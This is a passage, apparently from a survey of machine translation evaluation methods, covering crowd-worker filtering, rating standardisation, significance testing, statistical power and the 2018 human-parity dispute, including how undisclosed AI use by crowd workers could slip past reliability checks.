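To decide whose work not to pay for, they compared each worker's average ratings for references, ordinary system outputs and damaged copies. A worker who clicks at random gives all three nearly the same average. The *crowd-alone* software that Graham released flags workers for this, for finishing a HIT very quickly, for giving the same rating to a long run of translations, and for having had HITs rejected before. The researcher makes the final decision.

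### Who passes and who fails

The test measures whether a worker's ratings fall more when words are missing from a translation than they vary when the translation is unchanged. This is close to what evaluators want to know about a worker, but not the same, as some kinds of worker show.

Graham and colleagues accept that some workers may lack the literacy for the task, and they want the filter to exclude those workers' ratings. Whether it does depends partly on how much work they do. For example, an honest worker who reads slowly and sometimes misunderstands might mark damaged copies down by 15 points on average. If the differences for both kinds of pair are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20, this worker would pass slightly less than half the time after one HIT and more than nine times in ten after four, even though the ratings would be equally good in both cases.

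A consistent worker who misses subtle errors will pass the filter. The damaged copies lack at least about a fifth of their words and sometimes half, so a worker can reliably notice the damage without noticing that a translation has "cleaned all its cables" where the reference has "checked". Ul Haq, Castilho and Graham (2025), in *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality*, used the same kind of filter, which about 20% of their workers passed. They cite a 2017 finding that crowd workers detect subtle errors less well than professional translators. This weakness matters more as systems improve, because good systems seldom drop a whole phrase and differ mainly in small errors.

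A program could also pass just by rating each translation by the percentage of the reference's words that appear in it. If the reference has 18 words and the translation contains 12 of them, the rating is 67. If the damaged version loses five words, four of which were in the reference, the rating falls to 44. A repeated translation gets the same rating both times, and a reference rated against itself gets 100. The program would look more reliable than any human, although it can't tell a good paraphrase from a bad translation. BLEU works in roughly this way, and DA is supposed to provide an independent check on BLEU.

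Passing the test is evidence that a worker pays attention and uses the scale consistently, but much weaker evidence that the worker judges meaning well. To guard against a word-counting program, DA relies on other safeguards, such as checking working time and displaying all text as images.

### Workers who use AI

Ul Haq and colleagues (2025) still showed the text as images, but to stop workers from having the browser read the translations aloud. They also looked for HITs finished very quickly, sliders that never moved, and identical ratings throughout. AI models can now read text in images, so a worker can give a model a screenshot and ask for a rating. Images therefore do little more than block the simplest scripts and prevent copying and pasting.

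The best recent evidence about crowd workers' use of AI concerns written answers rather than ratings. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen workers use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The figure was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests less experienced researchers miss some cases. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

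Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, another crowdsourcing site, said they used language models to answer open-ended questions. They also cite research showing that presenting questions as images or disabling copy and paste reduces this use but does not end it, and that AI-written answers can pass standard quality checks.

These figures may not apply to DA. Moving a slider takes less effort than writing a paragraph, so a worker has less to gain from using AI on each item. However, a HIT has 100 items, and a worker could automate them all. AI use would also be harder to detect. The researchers who had noticed it relied mostly on writing style, very fast completion, and similar answers from different workers. Ratings have no writing style, so researchers would have to rely mainly on speed, and a program can wait before it moves the slider.

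The reliability test would not catch workers who use AI, because a competent model would mark down the damaged copies and rate the repeats about the same. The test could even increase the share of AI users among accepted workers. Suppose that 10 workers in 100 use AI and all of them pass, while 30% of the other 90 pass, which is close to the rate for Spanish-to-English adequacy. Then 10 AI users and 27 others are accepted, and the share rises from 10% to 27%. No study has yet measured how often this happens in DA.

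If a worker uses an AI to rate translations without disclosing it, the ratings might be quite good, but they would no longer be human ratings. Some of the automatic metrics that researchers test against DA ratings are now language models, so undisclosed AI ratings could make these metrics look better than they are.

### Modelling workers instead of excluding them

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2018), in *Towards Efficient Machine Translation Evaluation by Modelling Annotators*, argued that the filter discards too much good work. They analysed data from WMT 2016 in which many workers rated each individual translation. They took the ratings of workers who passed the filter, standardised to adjust for each worker's leniency and use of the scale, and treated the average for each translation as its true quality. They then measured how closely each worker's ratings correlated with those averages.

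Few inaccurate workers passed the filter, but it also rejected about a third of the workers whose correlation was above 0.6. Mathur and colleagues blamed the rejections on the small number of control items, because a test on ten pairs often misses a real difference. More pairs would help, but they would replace translations that count towards the results.

The filter did worst on Turkish to English, where 67.58% of the 256 workers failed. Whether workers passed was a poor guide to their accuracy. The accepted group could include workers with a correlation as low as 0.2, and they counted as much as the best workers.

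Mathur and colleagues proposed keeping everyone and giving more weight to the better workers. In their model, the rating $r_{ij}$ that worker $j$ gives to translation $i$ comes from a normal distribution:

$$r_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_i + \beta_j,\ \frac{1}{\tau_j}\right)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the translation's true quality, $\beta_j$ is the worker's leniency, and $\tau_j$ is the worker's precision, which is high when the ratings stay close to the true quality after allowing for leniency. The model assumes in advance that the qualities follow a standard normal distribution. If the leniency and precision of every worker were known, the best estimate of a translation's quality from its ratings would be

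$$\hat{\mu}_i = \frac{\sum_j \tau_j\,(r_{ij} - \beta_j)}{1 + \sum_j \tau_j}$$

A worker with a precision of 4 therefore counts 16 times as much as one with a precision of 0.25. In practice nobody knows the workers' precisions, so an algorithm estimates them together with the quality of the translations. The control items still help, because the model includes the constraints that a damaged copy is worse than its original and that a repeat is about as good as the first showing.

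Mathur and colleagues tested the model on the Turkish-to-English data, which had 560 translations with at least 15 accepted ratings each. Using five workers per translation, its estimates correlated at 0.72 with the averages of the accepted ratings, compared with 0.65 for a plain average of standardised ratings. They chose this dataset because it had so many poor workers, so the gain would probably be smaller on other datasets. It would probably also be smaller for system scores, where the noise from individual workers largely cancels out.

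The model also failed on one worker who rated every translation in one HIT at 0 and gave mostly 100s elsewhere, because a single leniency value can't describe such a worker. Researchers would still need to look for such patterns by hand, as they do when deciding about payment.

Mathur and colleagues also suggested replacing all 30 control items with translations from the previous year that already had reliable ratings. The correlation between a worker's scores and those ratings would measure the worker's reliability, and the shared items would put scores from different years on the same scale. But this would give up part of DA's original principle, because workers would again have to agree with other people, though with a large group of raters instead of a few experts.

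### Shared control tasks at WMT

The WMT organisers dropped quality-control checks in 2025 because the checks cost too much and were not reliable enough, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). By then, WMT was evaluating most language pairs with *Error Span Annotation* (ESA), in which annotators mark the errors in a translation and then rate it from 0 to 100.

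Studies of ESA had shown how often conscientious people miss a planted error. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan planted 12 damaged translations in every 100 segments. In one, "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" became "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never". Professional translators rated the original above its damaged copy in 86% of cases without AI help, and in 76% when an AI had already highlighted errors but deliberately left out the planted ones. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) reports 78% for MQM, a more detailed method in which annotators also label the type of each error.

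If annotators pass each check 86% of the time, only about 22% of them would pass ten in a row, so a rule that excluded people for one failure would exclude most of them. DA's rank-sum test is less strict because it evaluates all the pairs together.

WMT replaced these checks with a *control task* of about an hour, in which every annotator for a language pair evaluated the same translations once. Researchers can compare the answers to estimate how harsh and how reliable each annotator is. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) say in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that earlier research found this more effective than attention checks.

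Agreement on the control tasks varied enormously. For some of the language pairs, Kocmi and colleagues give these average correlations between pairs of annotators, along with the human scores of the systems:

| English to | Annotators | Correlation on control task | Lowest and highest system score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 3 | 0.96 | 0.9–78.5 |
| Bhojpuri | 4 | 0.85 | 1.7–94.9 |
| Icelandic | 5 | 0.69 | 10.5–87.5 |
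| Ukrainian | 2 | 0.64 | 79.8–90.3 |
| Japanese | 40 | 0.28 | 67.8–89.2 |
| Chinese | 39 | 0.23 | 70.5–88.4 |
| Maasai | 4 | 0.17 | 0.5–9.8 |

Correlation is higher when the translations differ greatly in quality, so it can't be used on its own to rank annotators. The Chinese and Japanese annotators were professional translators or linguists with experience of evaluating machine translation, while the Egyptian Arabic, Bhojpuri, Ukrainian and Maasai annotators came from a paid crowd. Some Egyptian Arabic systems scored near zero and others above 70, so annotators could easily agree on which translations were bad. The Chinese systems were much closer together. Ukrainian doesn't fit this pattern, but its figure comes from a single pair of annotators. A low correlation on a control task may therefore mean that the annotators were careless or merely that the translations were similar in quality.

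Agreement also can't rule out problems that affect a whole group. The four crowd annotators for English to Serbian had a correlation of 0.57, in the middle of the range. A researcher with translation experience checked their work and found that they had left some non-existent words unmarked and marked some correct passages as errors. They had also penalised translations written in the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, but so inconsistently that those translations' scores ranged from 10 to 90.

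WMT seems to have brought attention checks back in 2026. That year's human evaluation had 383 annotators, and *In the Blind* mentions a separate pool of attention checks in the released data.

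## How ratings become a system score

Workers who pass the reliability test still use the slider differently. One may put most translations between 70 and 90, while another spreads the same translations between 10 and 60. Graham and colleagues therefore put all the ratings on a common scale before averaging them.

### Standardised ratings

For each worker, they calculate the mean of the worker's ratings and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings spread around that mean. If worker $w$ gives translation $i$ the rating $x_{wi}$, the *standardised rating*, or *z-score*, is

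$$z_{wi} = \frac{x_{wi} - \bar{x}_w}{s_w}$$

where $\bar{x}_w$ is the worker's mean and $s_w$ the worker's standard deviation. A z-score of 0.5 means that the translation is half a standard deviation better than what this worker usually sees. The *system score* of system $k$ is the mean of its $n_k$ accepted standardised ratings:

$$S_k = \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{(w,i) \in k} z_{wi}$$

Suppose that worker P has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10, and worker Q has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 20. Each of two systems has three ratings:

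| | From worker P | From worker Q | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| System X, raw | 85 | 44, 48 | 59.0 |
| System Y, raw | 78, 80 | 36 | 64.7 |
| System X, standardised | 0.5 | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.37 |
| System Y, standardised | −0.2, 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.13 |

Y has the higher raw mean, but only because two of its three ratings came from the lenient worker. X has the higher standardised mean because both workers rated X above their own average and neither rated Y above it. Standardising also divides by each worker's standard deviation, so four points above average count as 0.4 from P but only 0.2 from Q, who moves the slider further for the same difference in quality.

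In 2022, WMT had several annotators rate the same set of translations. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, found that these annotators used the 0–100 scale very differently.

Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, reconstructed the calculation that WMT used from 2018 to 2020. WMT computed each worker's mean and standard deviation from every item in the worker's HITs, including the damaged copies and references, but computed system scores only from genuine outputs and their repeats. If a system's translation of a segment had several ratings, WMT averaged them first so that every segment counted equally. It also dropped any worker who gave every item the same rating, because the standard deviation would be zero.

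A standardised score has no meaning outside its own evaluation. Zero is the average of whatever the workers rated, so a system that scores 0.2 one year may be worse than one that scores −0.1 the next. WMT therefore published raw averages as well, but ranked the systems by the standardised ones.

### When standardising misleads

The formula treats a worker's high average as leniency, but the average may also be high because the translations were good. For example, one of two equally strict workers might see only strong systems and give three translations 90, 80 and 70, while the other sees only weak systems and gives 50, 40 and 30. Both sets of ratings have a standard deviation of 10, so the first worker's 70 becomes −1 and the second worker's 50 becomes +1. The worse translation gets the better score, even though the raw ratings ranked the two correctly.

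Graham and colleagues prevent this by balancing the HITs. Each HIT contains about the same number of randomly chosen translations from every system, so with 12 systems and 70 outputs a worker sees five or six from each. Every worker then rates roughly the same mixture of good and bad translations, so differences between workers' averages mostly reflect the workers. Balance helps even without standardising, because a harsh worker lowers all the systems' scores by about the same amount. The WMT organisers gave another reason for balancing, which is that people adjust their use of the scale to the quality they have been seeing, and balanced HITs make this affect all systems alike.

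In 2019 WMT began to show raters whole documents, one sentence after another, because some translation errors are visible only in context. All the sentences of a document came from one system, which made it impossible to balance most HITs across systems. Documents often had more than ten segments and there were often ten or more systems, so the 70 segments in a HIT could not cover every system. In the 2019 English-to-Lithuanian evaluation, for example, the system online-X appeared in 38 HITs, and only 17 of these also contained translations by online-A.

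Knowles tested what this did to the rankings by removing one competitor, or a group of them, from the published data and recalculating everything. If standardising corrected only for differences between workers, the remaining systems should stay in the same order. The table counts the evaluations (one language pair in one year) in which they did not:

| Ratings removed | Isolated sentences, 21 evaluations: order changed | Isolated sentences: clusters changed | Documents, 25 evaluations: order changed | Documents: clusters changed |
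|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 4 | 1 | 18 | 12 |
| Lowest-ranked system | 4 | 3 | 18 | 10 |
| Highest-ranked system | 0 | 1 | 17 | 10 |

The *clusters* are groups of systems that WMT could not clearly separate. When Knowles removed a system, rankings from balanced HITs barely changed, but most of the document-based rankings did. Removing a system also removes data, so Knowles repeated the test by keeping the human translations and dividing their ratings by a number between 1.25 and 10 to simulate a worse system. The document-based rankings were again much less stable, though very large reductions also changed some of the balanced rankings.

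Most of the changes were small, such as two neighbouring systems trading places, but a few would have altered what readers concluded from the results. In the 2020 English-to-German evaluation, the systems AFRL and PROMT_NMT were statistically tied, with AFRL slightly ahead. Knowles left both systems' ratings unchanged and lowered the ratings given to the human translators. Dividing those ratings by 1.5 made AFRL significantly better, but dividing them by 2 made PROMT_NMT significantly better. For Chinese to English that year, WMT had announced a single winner, VolcTrans, which lost its clear lead once the human translators' ratings were low enough.

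The problem was worse in some WMT data, which identified each HIT instead of each person, so the mean and standard deviation came from one HIT at a time. A person's other HITs could not offset an unusually strong or weak one. Documents also differed in difficulty. Raters scored some English-to-Lithuanian documents high for nearly every system and others low for nearly every machine system. Since the systems' samples contained different documents, a small difference between two systems' scores could partly reflect the difficulty of their documents.

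Knowles suggested having raters score every system on the same documents, or putting all systems' versions of a document into one HIT. With the second option, raters would tire of the repetition and be tempted to compare systems, which DA was meant to avoid. Another proposal was to have every rater score the same calibration set, like the control task WMT used in 2025. Raters' means and standard deviations on this set can be compared fairly, although raters may behave differently when they move on to better or worse translations.

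### Why averages are more reliable than ratings

A single standardised rating is a poor measure of a system. The worker may have misread the sentence or nudged the slider too far, and the sentence itself may have been unusually easy. But these errors are as likely to be positive as negative, so they tend to cancel out in an average. If the ratings are independent and have a standard deviation of $s$, the typical error in the average of $n$ ratings, its *standard error*, is

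$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Standardised ratings have a standard deviation of about 1, so a system score averaged from 1,280 ratings has a standard error of about 0.028. Halving that error would take four times as many ratings. The difference between two such scores has a larger standard error, about 0.04, because both scores contain error.

Each system's average becomes more accurate as it receives more ratings, regardless of how many other systems are evaluated, which was not true of relative ranking. Averaging reduces only random error, so if all workers overlook the same kind of mistake, more ratings will not correct the score.

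### Testing whether one system is better

Graham and colleagues use the rank-sum test to decide whether a difference between two systems, X and Y, could be due to chance. They apply the test, which they also use to filter workers, to the two systems' standardised ratings. This amounts to comparing every rating of X with every rating of Y and counting how often X's is higher. If the systems are equally good, X's rating should be higher about half the time.

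In the example with workers P and Q, X's three ratings are the three highest of the six. There are 20 ways to choose three ranks out of six, and only one of them gives X the top three, so p = 1/20 = 0.05. This is the lowest p-value possible with three ratings per system, and the threshold is a p-value *below* 0.05, so three ratings per system can never be enough.

Graham and colleagues test each pair of systems once, checking only whether the higher-scoring system is significantly better, because they consider the order already known. But the order comes from the same ratings, so about 10% of equally good pairs will appear significantly different, instead of 5%. Twelve systems make 66 pairs, so if all twelve were equally good, six or seven pairs would probably still appear different. A single significant result near the threshold is therefore weak evidence. A stricter threshold such as 0.01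 reduces the problem.

WMT used the pairwise significance tests to group systems into clusters. Its tables listed systems from the highest standardised score to the lowest, and the organisers drew a line below a system only if it was significantly better than every system beneath it. If systems A, B and C finish in that order, but the only significant difference is between A and C, no line can go below A or B. All three then share a cluster, even though A is significantly better than C. Systems in the same cluster are therefore not necessarily equally good, and the evaluation may even have found a significant difference between some of them.

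### Repeating the WMT 2012 evaluation

Graham and colleagues tried this whole procedure at full scale when they repeated WMT's 2012 evaluation. They randomly sampled the translations originally submitted by 12 Spanish-to-English systems and 11 English-to-Spanish systems. Workers supplied about 82,000 adequacy ratings and 62,000 fluency ratings, including those for control items. Filtering left about 41,000 adequacy ratings and 36,000 fluency ratings.

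Each accepted HIT contributes 80 ratings to the system scores, 70 from its outputs and ten from repeats. The 192 accepted adequacy HITs for Spanish to English therefore gave an average of 192 × 80 / 12 = 1,280 ratings for each of the 12 systems. The fluency average was 1,013. For English to Spanish, the averages were 1,484 for adequacy and 1,535 for fluency.

Graham and colleagues reported these scores for Spanish to English:

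| System | Adequacy, standardised | Adequacy, raw | Fluency, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.21 | 65.7 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.15 | 62.0 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.12 | 61.7 | 0.24 |
| D | 0.12 | 61.7 | 0.14 |
| E | 0.10 | 60.6 | 0.16 |
| F | 0.03 | 59.4 | 0.00 |
| H | 0.03 | 59.4 | −0.05 |
| G | 0.02 | 59.2 | −0.03 |
| J | −0.03 | 58.3 | 0.04 |
| K | −0.05 | 57.1 | −0.06 |
| L | −0.17 | 53.5 | −0.21 |
| M | −0.54 | 42.6 | −0.70 |

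The table orders systems by adequacy score, while the letters follow the final ranking after significance tests. The two orders differ for B and C because fluency breaks ties in adequacy. C's adequacy score is slightly higher than B's, but not significantly, and B ranks second because it is significantly more fluent. System A ranks first without a tie-break because its adequacy score is significantly higher than every other system's. Its lead over C is only 0.06, close to the smallest difference that 1,280 ratings per system can detect.

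For English to Spanish the middle of the field was tighter:

| System | Adequacy, standardised | Adequacy, raw | Fluency, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.18 | 65.7 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.05 | 61.8 | 0.13 |
| C | 0.05 | 60.4 | 0.12 |
| E | 0.05 | 61.4 | 0.07 |
| F | 0.03 | 61.5 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.02 | 60.3 | 0.09 |
| J | −0.03 | 58.3 | −0.13 |
| K | −0.07 | 56.7 | −0.14 |
| G | −0.08 | 57.0 | −0.08 |
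| H | −0.10 | 57.3 | −0.08 |
| L | −0.11 | 57.2 | −0.17 |

System A won outright again. Systems B to F tied for second place on adequacy, and fluency separated some of them. Only A, B and C stand for the same systems in both tables, and they took the first three places in both directions.

Standardising made little difference, as expected with balanced HITs. For Spanish to English, the raw averages gave the same order as the standardised ones. For English to Spanish, C rose two places and K rose from last to eighth, but the systems they passed had very similar scores.

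The new rankings mostly agreed with WMT's. They conflicted once for Spanish to English, where WMT had found D significantly better than B, but the crowd found no difference in adequacy and rated B more fluent. For English to Spanish, three of WMT's significant differences did not reappear (E over F, J over K, and L over K), all between systems with close scores. Since the two evaluations used different judges and questions, this much agreement is good evidence that the crowd and WMT's judges were measuring something similar.

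### Significant differences from the same number of judgements

The crowd ratings separated more pairs of systems than WMT's judgements had, but there were also more ratings than judgements. Graham and colleagues therefore cut their data to the size of WMT's official results, which used 475 judgements per system for Spanish to English and 670 for English to Spanish. WMT had collected several times as many judgements but discarded those from judges who disagreed too often with experts.

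It isn't obvious what counts as the same amount of work. A judge probably reads each of the five translations in a ranking about twice, which makes ten readings for ten pairwise comparisons. A DA worker reads and rates ten translations to produce ten ratings. Graham and colleagues therefore counted one comparison as equal to one rating, and compared the share of system pairs that each method could separate:

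| Threshold | Spanish to English: ranking | Spanish to English: DA | English to Spanish: ranking | English to Spanish: DA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p < 0.05 | 19.7% | 69.7% | 16.4% | 65.5% |
| p < 0.01 | 6.1% | 56.1% | 5.5% | 52.7% |
| p < 0.001 | none | 39.4% | none | 41.8% |

For Spanish to English, DA found significant differences between systems in 46 of the 66 pairs, compared with 13 for relative ranking. DA's advantage also grows at stricter thresholds, so false positives near the 0.05 threshold cannot explain it.

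Much of DA's advantage comes from reusing ratings. To compare two systems, Graham and colleagues could use all 475 DA ratings of each. For the rankings, they used a sign test, which counts only the times a judge ranked those two systems against each other. With 12 systems, that is well under a hundred. Having so few direct comparisons is a real weakness of relative ranking, but the sign test also ignores how each system ranked against other opponents. The method that WMT adopted in 2014 uses that evidence and might have narrowed the gap. Graham and colleagues also don't specify whether the 475 DA ratings were for adequacy alone or they added fluency ratings to break ties, which would have given DA twice as much data. Neither point seems large enough to reverse a result of 46 pairs to 13.

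In WMT's own trial in 2016, the two methods gave highly correlated results, and DA became the official method the following year.

### How many ratings are enough

The number of ratings needed to tell systems apart depends on how close the systems are in quality. When Graham and colleagues added the Spanish-to-English HITs in the order workers finished them, 300 adequacy ratings per system were enough to separate the best systems from those in the middle and at the bottom. Separating closer systems took far more, and going from 1,200 to 1,280 ratings per system still produced further significant differences.

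Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2020), in *Statistical Power and Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, calculated this in advance for the rank-sum test. The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a difference that really exists. By a convention from the behavioural sciences, researchers usually aim for 0.8, which means missing one real difference in five. As the size of the difference, they used the probability that a translation by the better system gets a lower rating than a translation by the worse one. At 0.5 the systems are equal. An earlier version, Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, extends the calculation to 2,970 translations per system. These are some of the results:

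| Translations per system | Power at 0.40 | Power at 0.44 | Power at 0.47 | Power at 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0.438 | 0.188 | 0.081 | 0.056 |
| 385 | 0.998 | 0.824 | 0.302 | 0.077 |
| 1,485 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.809 | 0.156 |
| 2,970 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.267 |

WMT's usual sample of about 1,500 translations is therefore enough for systems as close as 0.47, while 385 will do for a difference of 0.44. A standard approximation gives nearly the same figures. If $p$ is the probability in the column headings, the number of translations per system needed for a power of 0.8 in a two-sided test is

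$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{6\,(0.5 - p)^2} \approx \frac{1.3}{(0.5 - p)^2}$$

This gives about 360 translations at 0.44, 1,450 at 0.47 and 13,000 at 0.49. The last figure is far more than WMT's test sets contain. Some systems are too similar for DA to tell apart at a reasonable cost. WMT did not always reach 1,500 ratings per system. Its 2020 English-to-German evaluation had about 1,124, which means a power of roughly 0.7 at 0.47.

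Low statistical power matters most when the main finding is a tie. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* claimed parity because it found no significant difference between machine and human translations, and it reported at least 1,827 ratings per system. Graham and colleagues found that this number included control items, and that the remaining ratings covered only 181 different translations per system, with about nine ratings each. They recommend using the number of different translations as the sample size, as WMT did, and reporting the number of ratings separately.

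They then re-evaluated three of the study's sets of English translations: the human translations, machine translations that people had corrected, and the output of the best system. Workers rated 863 to 904 different segments from each set, in context. The human translations scored 0.143, significantly higher than the corrected ones (0.038) and the best system (0.036). The same workers also rated 106 to 114 whole documents per set. The gap between the human translations and the best system was slightly larger on these ratings, 0.184 against 0.050, but it was not significant.

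The problem extends beyond translation. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined experiments across language processing and found that most human evaluations had too few items or raters to detect small effects.

### Scores for single segments

A system score can be accurate even if each translation has only one rating, because the errors cancel across hundreds of translations. A score for a single translation is reliable only if many workers rate that translation. Researchers need such scores to test whether a metric can distinguish good individual translations from bad ones.

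Graham, Mathur and Baldwin (2015), in *Accurate Evaluation of Segment-level Machine Translation Metrics*, measured how many it takes. They collected 40 accepted ratings for each of 280 Spanish-to-English translations, and then did the whole thing again. This took about 64,000 ratings, of which they could use about 22,000. They averaged the first few ratings of each translation in both rounds and checked how closely the two sets of averages correlated:

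| Ratings per translation | Correlation between the two rounds | Correlation predicted from a single rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | – |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 15 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The last column is not from their paper. It follows from assuming that each rating is the translation's quality plus independent noise. In that case the correlation for single ratings, $r_1 = 0.41$, is the share of the variation that comes from quality, and the correlation for averages of $N$ ratings is

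$$r_N = \frac{N r_1}{1 + (N-1)\,r_1}$$

The prediction fits closely, so the noise in the ratings does seem to average out, in line with the theory. Smaller experiments on English into Spanish, Russian and German also reached about 0.9 with 15 ratings, and Graham and colleagues settled on 15 as sufficient. By that standard, scoring every segment of a 3,000-segment test set for one system would take 45,000 accepted ratings, 30 times as many as a typical system score requires.

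The same figures show why nine ratings each of 181 translations are worth much less than 1,629 ratings of different translations. If 41% of the variation comes from differences between translations and 59% from noise, the standard error of a system score based on $n$ translations and $N$ ratings in total is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.41}{n} + \frac{0.59}{N}}$$

With 1,629 ratings of 181 translations, the standard error of a system's score is 0.051. If each rating were of a different translation, it would be 0.025. Unlimited ratings of the same 181 translations would reduce it only to 0.048, because the remaining error comes from which sentences were sampled. If all systems translate the same sentences, the difference between two systems' scores is more accurate than these figures suggest, since a hard sentence lowers both scores. The rank-sum test does not account for this because it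 treats the two sets of ratings as unrelated.

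## Whether crowd ratings measure translation quality

The argument for trusting crowd workers has three premises:

1. Workers who pass the reliability test can tell better translations from worse ones.
2. Their errors cancel in an average of many ratings.
3. What they are rating is translation quality.

The usual evidence that crowd ratings measure translation quality is that crowd rankings agree with other rankings. This agreement is evidence that workers can tell translations apart and that their errors cancel out. It is weaker evidence that they are rating quality, because people who make the same mistake also agree.

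### The 2016 trial

In 2016 WMT evaluated the same systems in two ways. Researchers ranked translations as in previous years, and crowd workers on Mechanical Turk rated them with DA. Graham reported how closely the two sets of system scores correlated:

| Translation direction | Correlation between DA and relative ranking |
|---|---|
| Czech to English | 0.997 |
| Finnish to English | 0.996 |
| Turkish to English | 0.988 |
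| English to Russian | 0.975 |
| German to English | 0.964 |
| Russian to English | 0.961 |
| Romanian to English | 0.920 |

The judges and the question were both different, so these correlations are good evidence that filtered workers can tell systems apart. The highest correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because one of the twelve Czech-to-English systems was far worse than the others, and any method that scored it far below the rest would have produced a high correlation. The Romanian-to-English systems were more evenly spread, and their correlation was the lowest.

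Direct Assessment (DA) showed almost as many significant differences between systems as relative ranking did. Graham considered this comparison unfair to DA because, when several systems produced an identical translation, WMT counted one ranking of it for all of them, whereas DA workers rated each copy separately.

Graham's slides mention that WMT was considering using DA alone the following year. Its reasons included the similar results, DA's speed, and the supply of crowd workers for translation into English. WMT made DA its official method in 2017. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) reports that WMT concentrated on adequacy because fluency ratings had correlated highly with adequacy ratings.

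### Text and audio ratings of ten systems

In a harder test, Ul Haq and colleagues had crowd workers rate nine machine systems and one human translation, Human-B, from WMT's 2022 German-to-English evaluation. In the text version, workers read each translation beside the reference. In the audio version, they read the reference but heard text-to-speech software read the translation. Each system received between 349 and 549 accepted ratings in each version.

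In the published rankings, the two versions put 36 of the 45 pairs of systems in the same order. Ul Haq and colleagues suggest that listening makes unnatural translations easier to notice, and the audio version did separate slightly more pairs, 23 compared with 21.

They also ran the audio version a second time and describe the correlation between the two runs as positive but weak. It was slightly higher than the correlation between audio and text, which they take as a sign that audio is reliable. They did not repeat the text version, so it is unclear from this study whether audio ratings are more repeatable than ordinary DA.

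WMT's crowd workers rated the same ten systems in 2022. The new text ranking agrees with theirs on only 19 of the 45 pairs of systems, and a random order would agree on slightly more on average. PROMT ranked last at WMT but third in the text version and first in the audio version. Lan-Bridge ranked first at WMT but ninth in both new versions.

Ul Haq and colleagues advise against comparing their results directly with WMT's, which used about 2,100 ratings per system. Small samples explain much of the disagreement. WMT's scores for the nine machine systems differed by at most 0.13. With about 420 ratings per system, the standard error of a difference is about 0.07, so many pairs could easily have swapped ranks.

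Sample size is a poor explanation for the change in Human-B's ranking. WMT's workers rated it significantly higher than PROMT. The new workers rated it lower than PROMT by more than three standard errors in the text version, and it came last in both versions. Only 42 workers supplied the accepted text ratings, so habits shared by a few workers who each rated many translations could have affected the result. Ul Haq and colleagues think that crowd workers prefer literal translations and mark down human translations that depart from the reference.

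### Errors that averaging does not remove

A preference for literal translations would not cancel in the average, because it pushes many workers' ratings in the same direction. Suppose that a standardised rating $r$ of a translation by system $k$ has three parts:

$$r = q_k + b_k + e$$

Here $q_k$ is the system's true quality, $b_k$ is how much workers as a group overrate or underrate that system, and $e$ is an error that varies from rating to rating and averages zero. As the number of ratings grows, the average approaches $q_k + b_k$, so more ratings do not remove $b_k$. As with reference bias, $b_k$ can change the ranking only if it differs between systems.

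For example, suppose a human translation is better than a machine translation by 0.20, but workers' preference for literal wording costs it 0.25. On average they will rate it 0.05 lower. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and the measured difference is exactly −0.05, the 95% confidence intervals are:

| Ratings per system | Confidence interval for the human translation's lead |
|---|---|
| 100 | −0.33 to 0.23 |
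| 1,500 | −0.12 to 0.02 |
| 10,000 | −0.08 to −0.02 |

Collecting more ratings only narrows the interval around the wrong value. With 100 ratings per system, the interval still includes the true value of 0.20. With 1,500, it excludes the true value and the two translations appear tied. With 10,000, the worse translation scores significantly higher.

The reliability test does not detect this kind of error, because a worker who prefers literal wording will still mark down translations with missing words and give repeated translations similar scores.

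### The claim of human parity

Shared errors became important in 2018, when Microsoft researchers announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* defines human parity as no statistically significant difference between the ratings of human and machine translations, so a less sensitive evaluation makes parity easier to achieve.

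Bilingual crowd workers rated nine sets of translations using source-based DA. Microsoft's best system, Combo-6, scored 0.237, not significantly higher than the 0.220 for a newly commissioned human translation. The human translation that WMT supplied as its reference scored only −0.115, but it was known to contain errors.

The researchers excluded workers who failed to notice damaged translations, ran the evaluation three times on one set of sentences, and ran it again on three other sets. They also warned that the result might not apply to other languages or kinds of text. However, the published scores combine the three runs on the same sentences, and nearly the same 15 people took part in each. Combining these runs reduces chance errors but not the errors those people share.

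*Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) and *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) re-examined the claim later that year. They objected to the text, the raters and the lack of context. Läubli and colleagues also doubted that earlier evidence for crowd workers still applied, because it came from older systems whose mistakes were easier to see.

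### Test text that was already a translation

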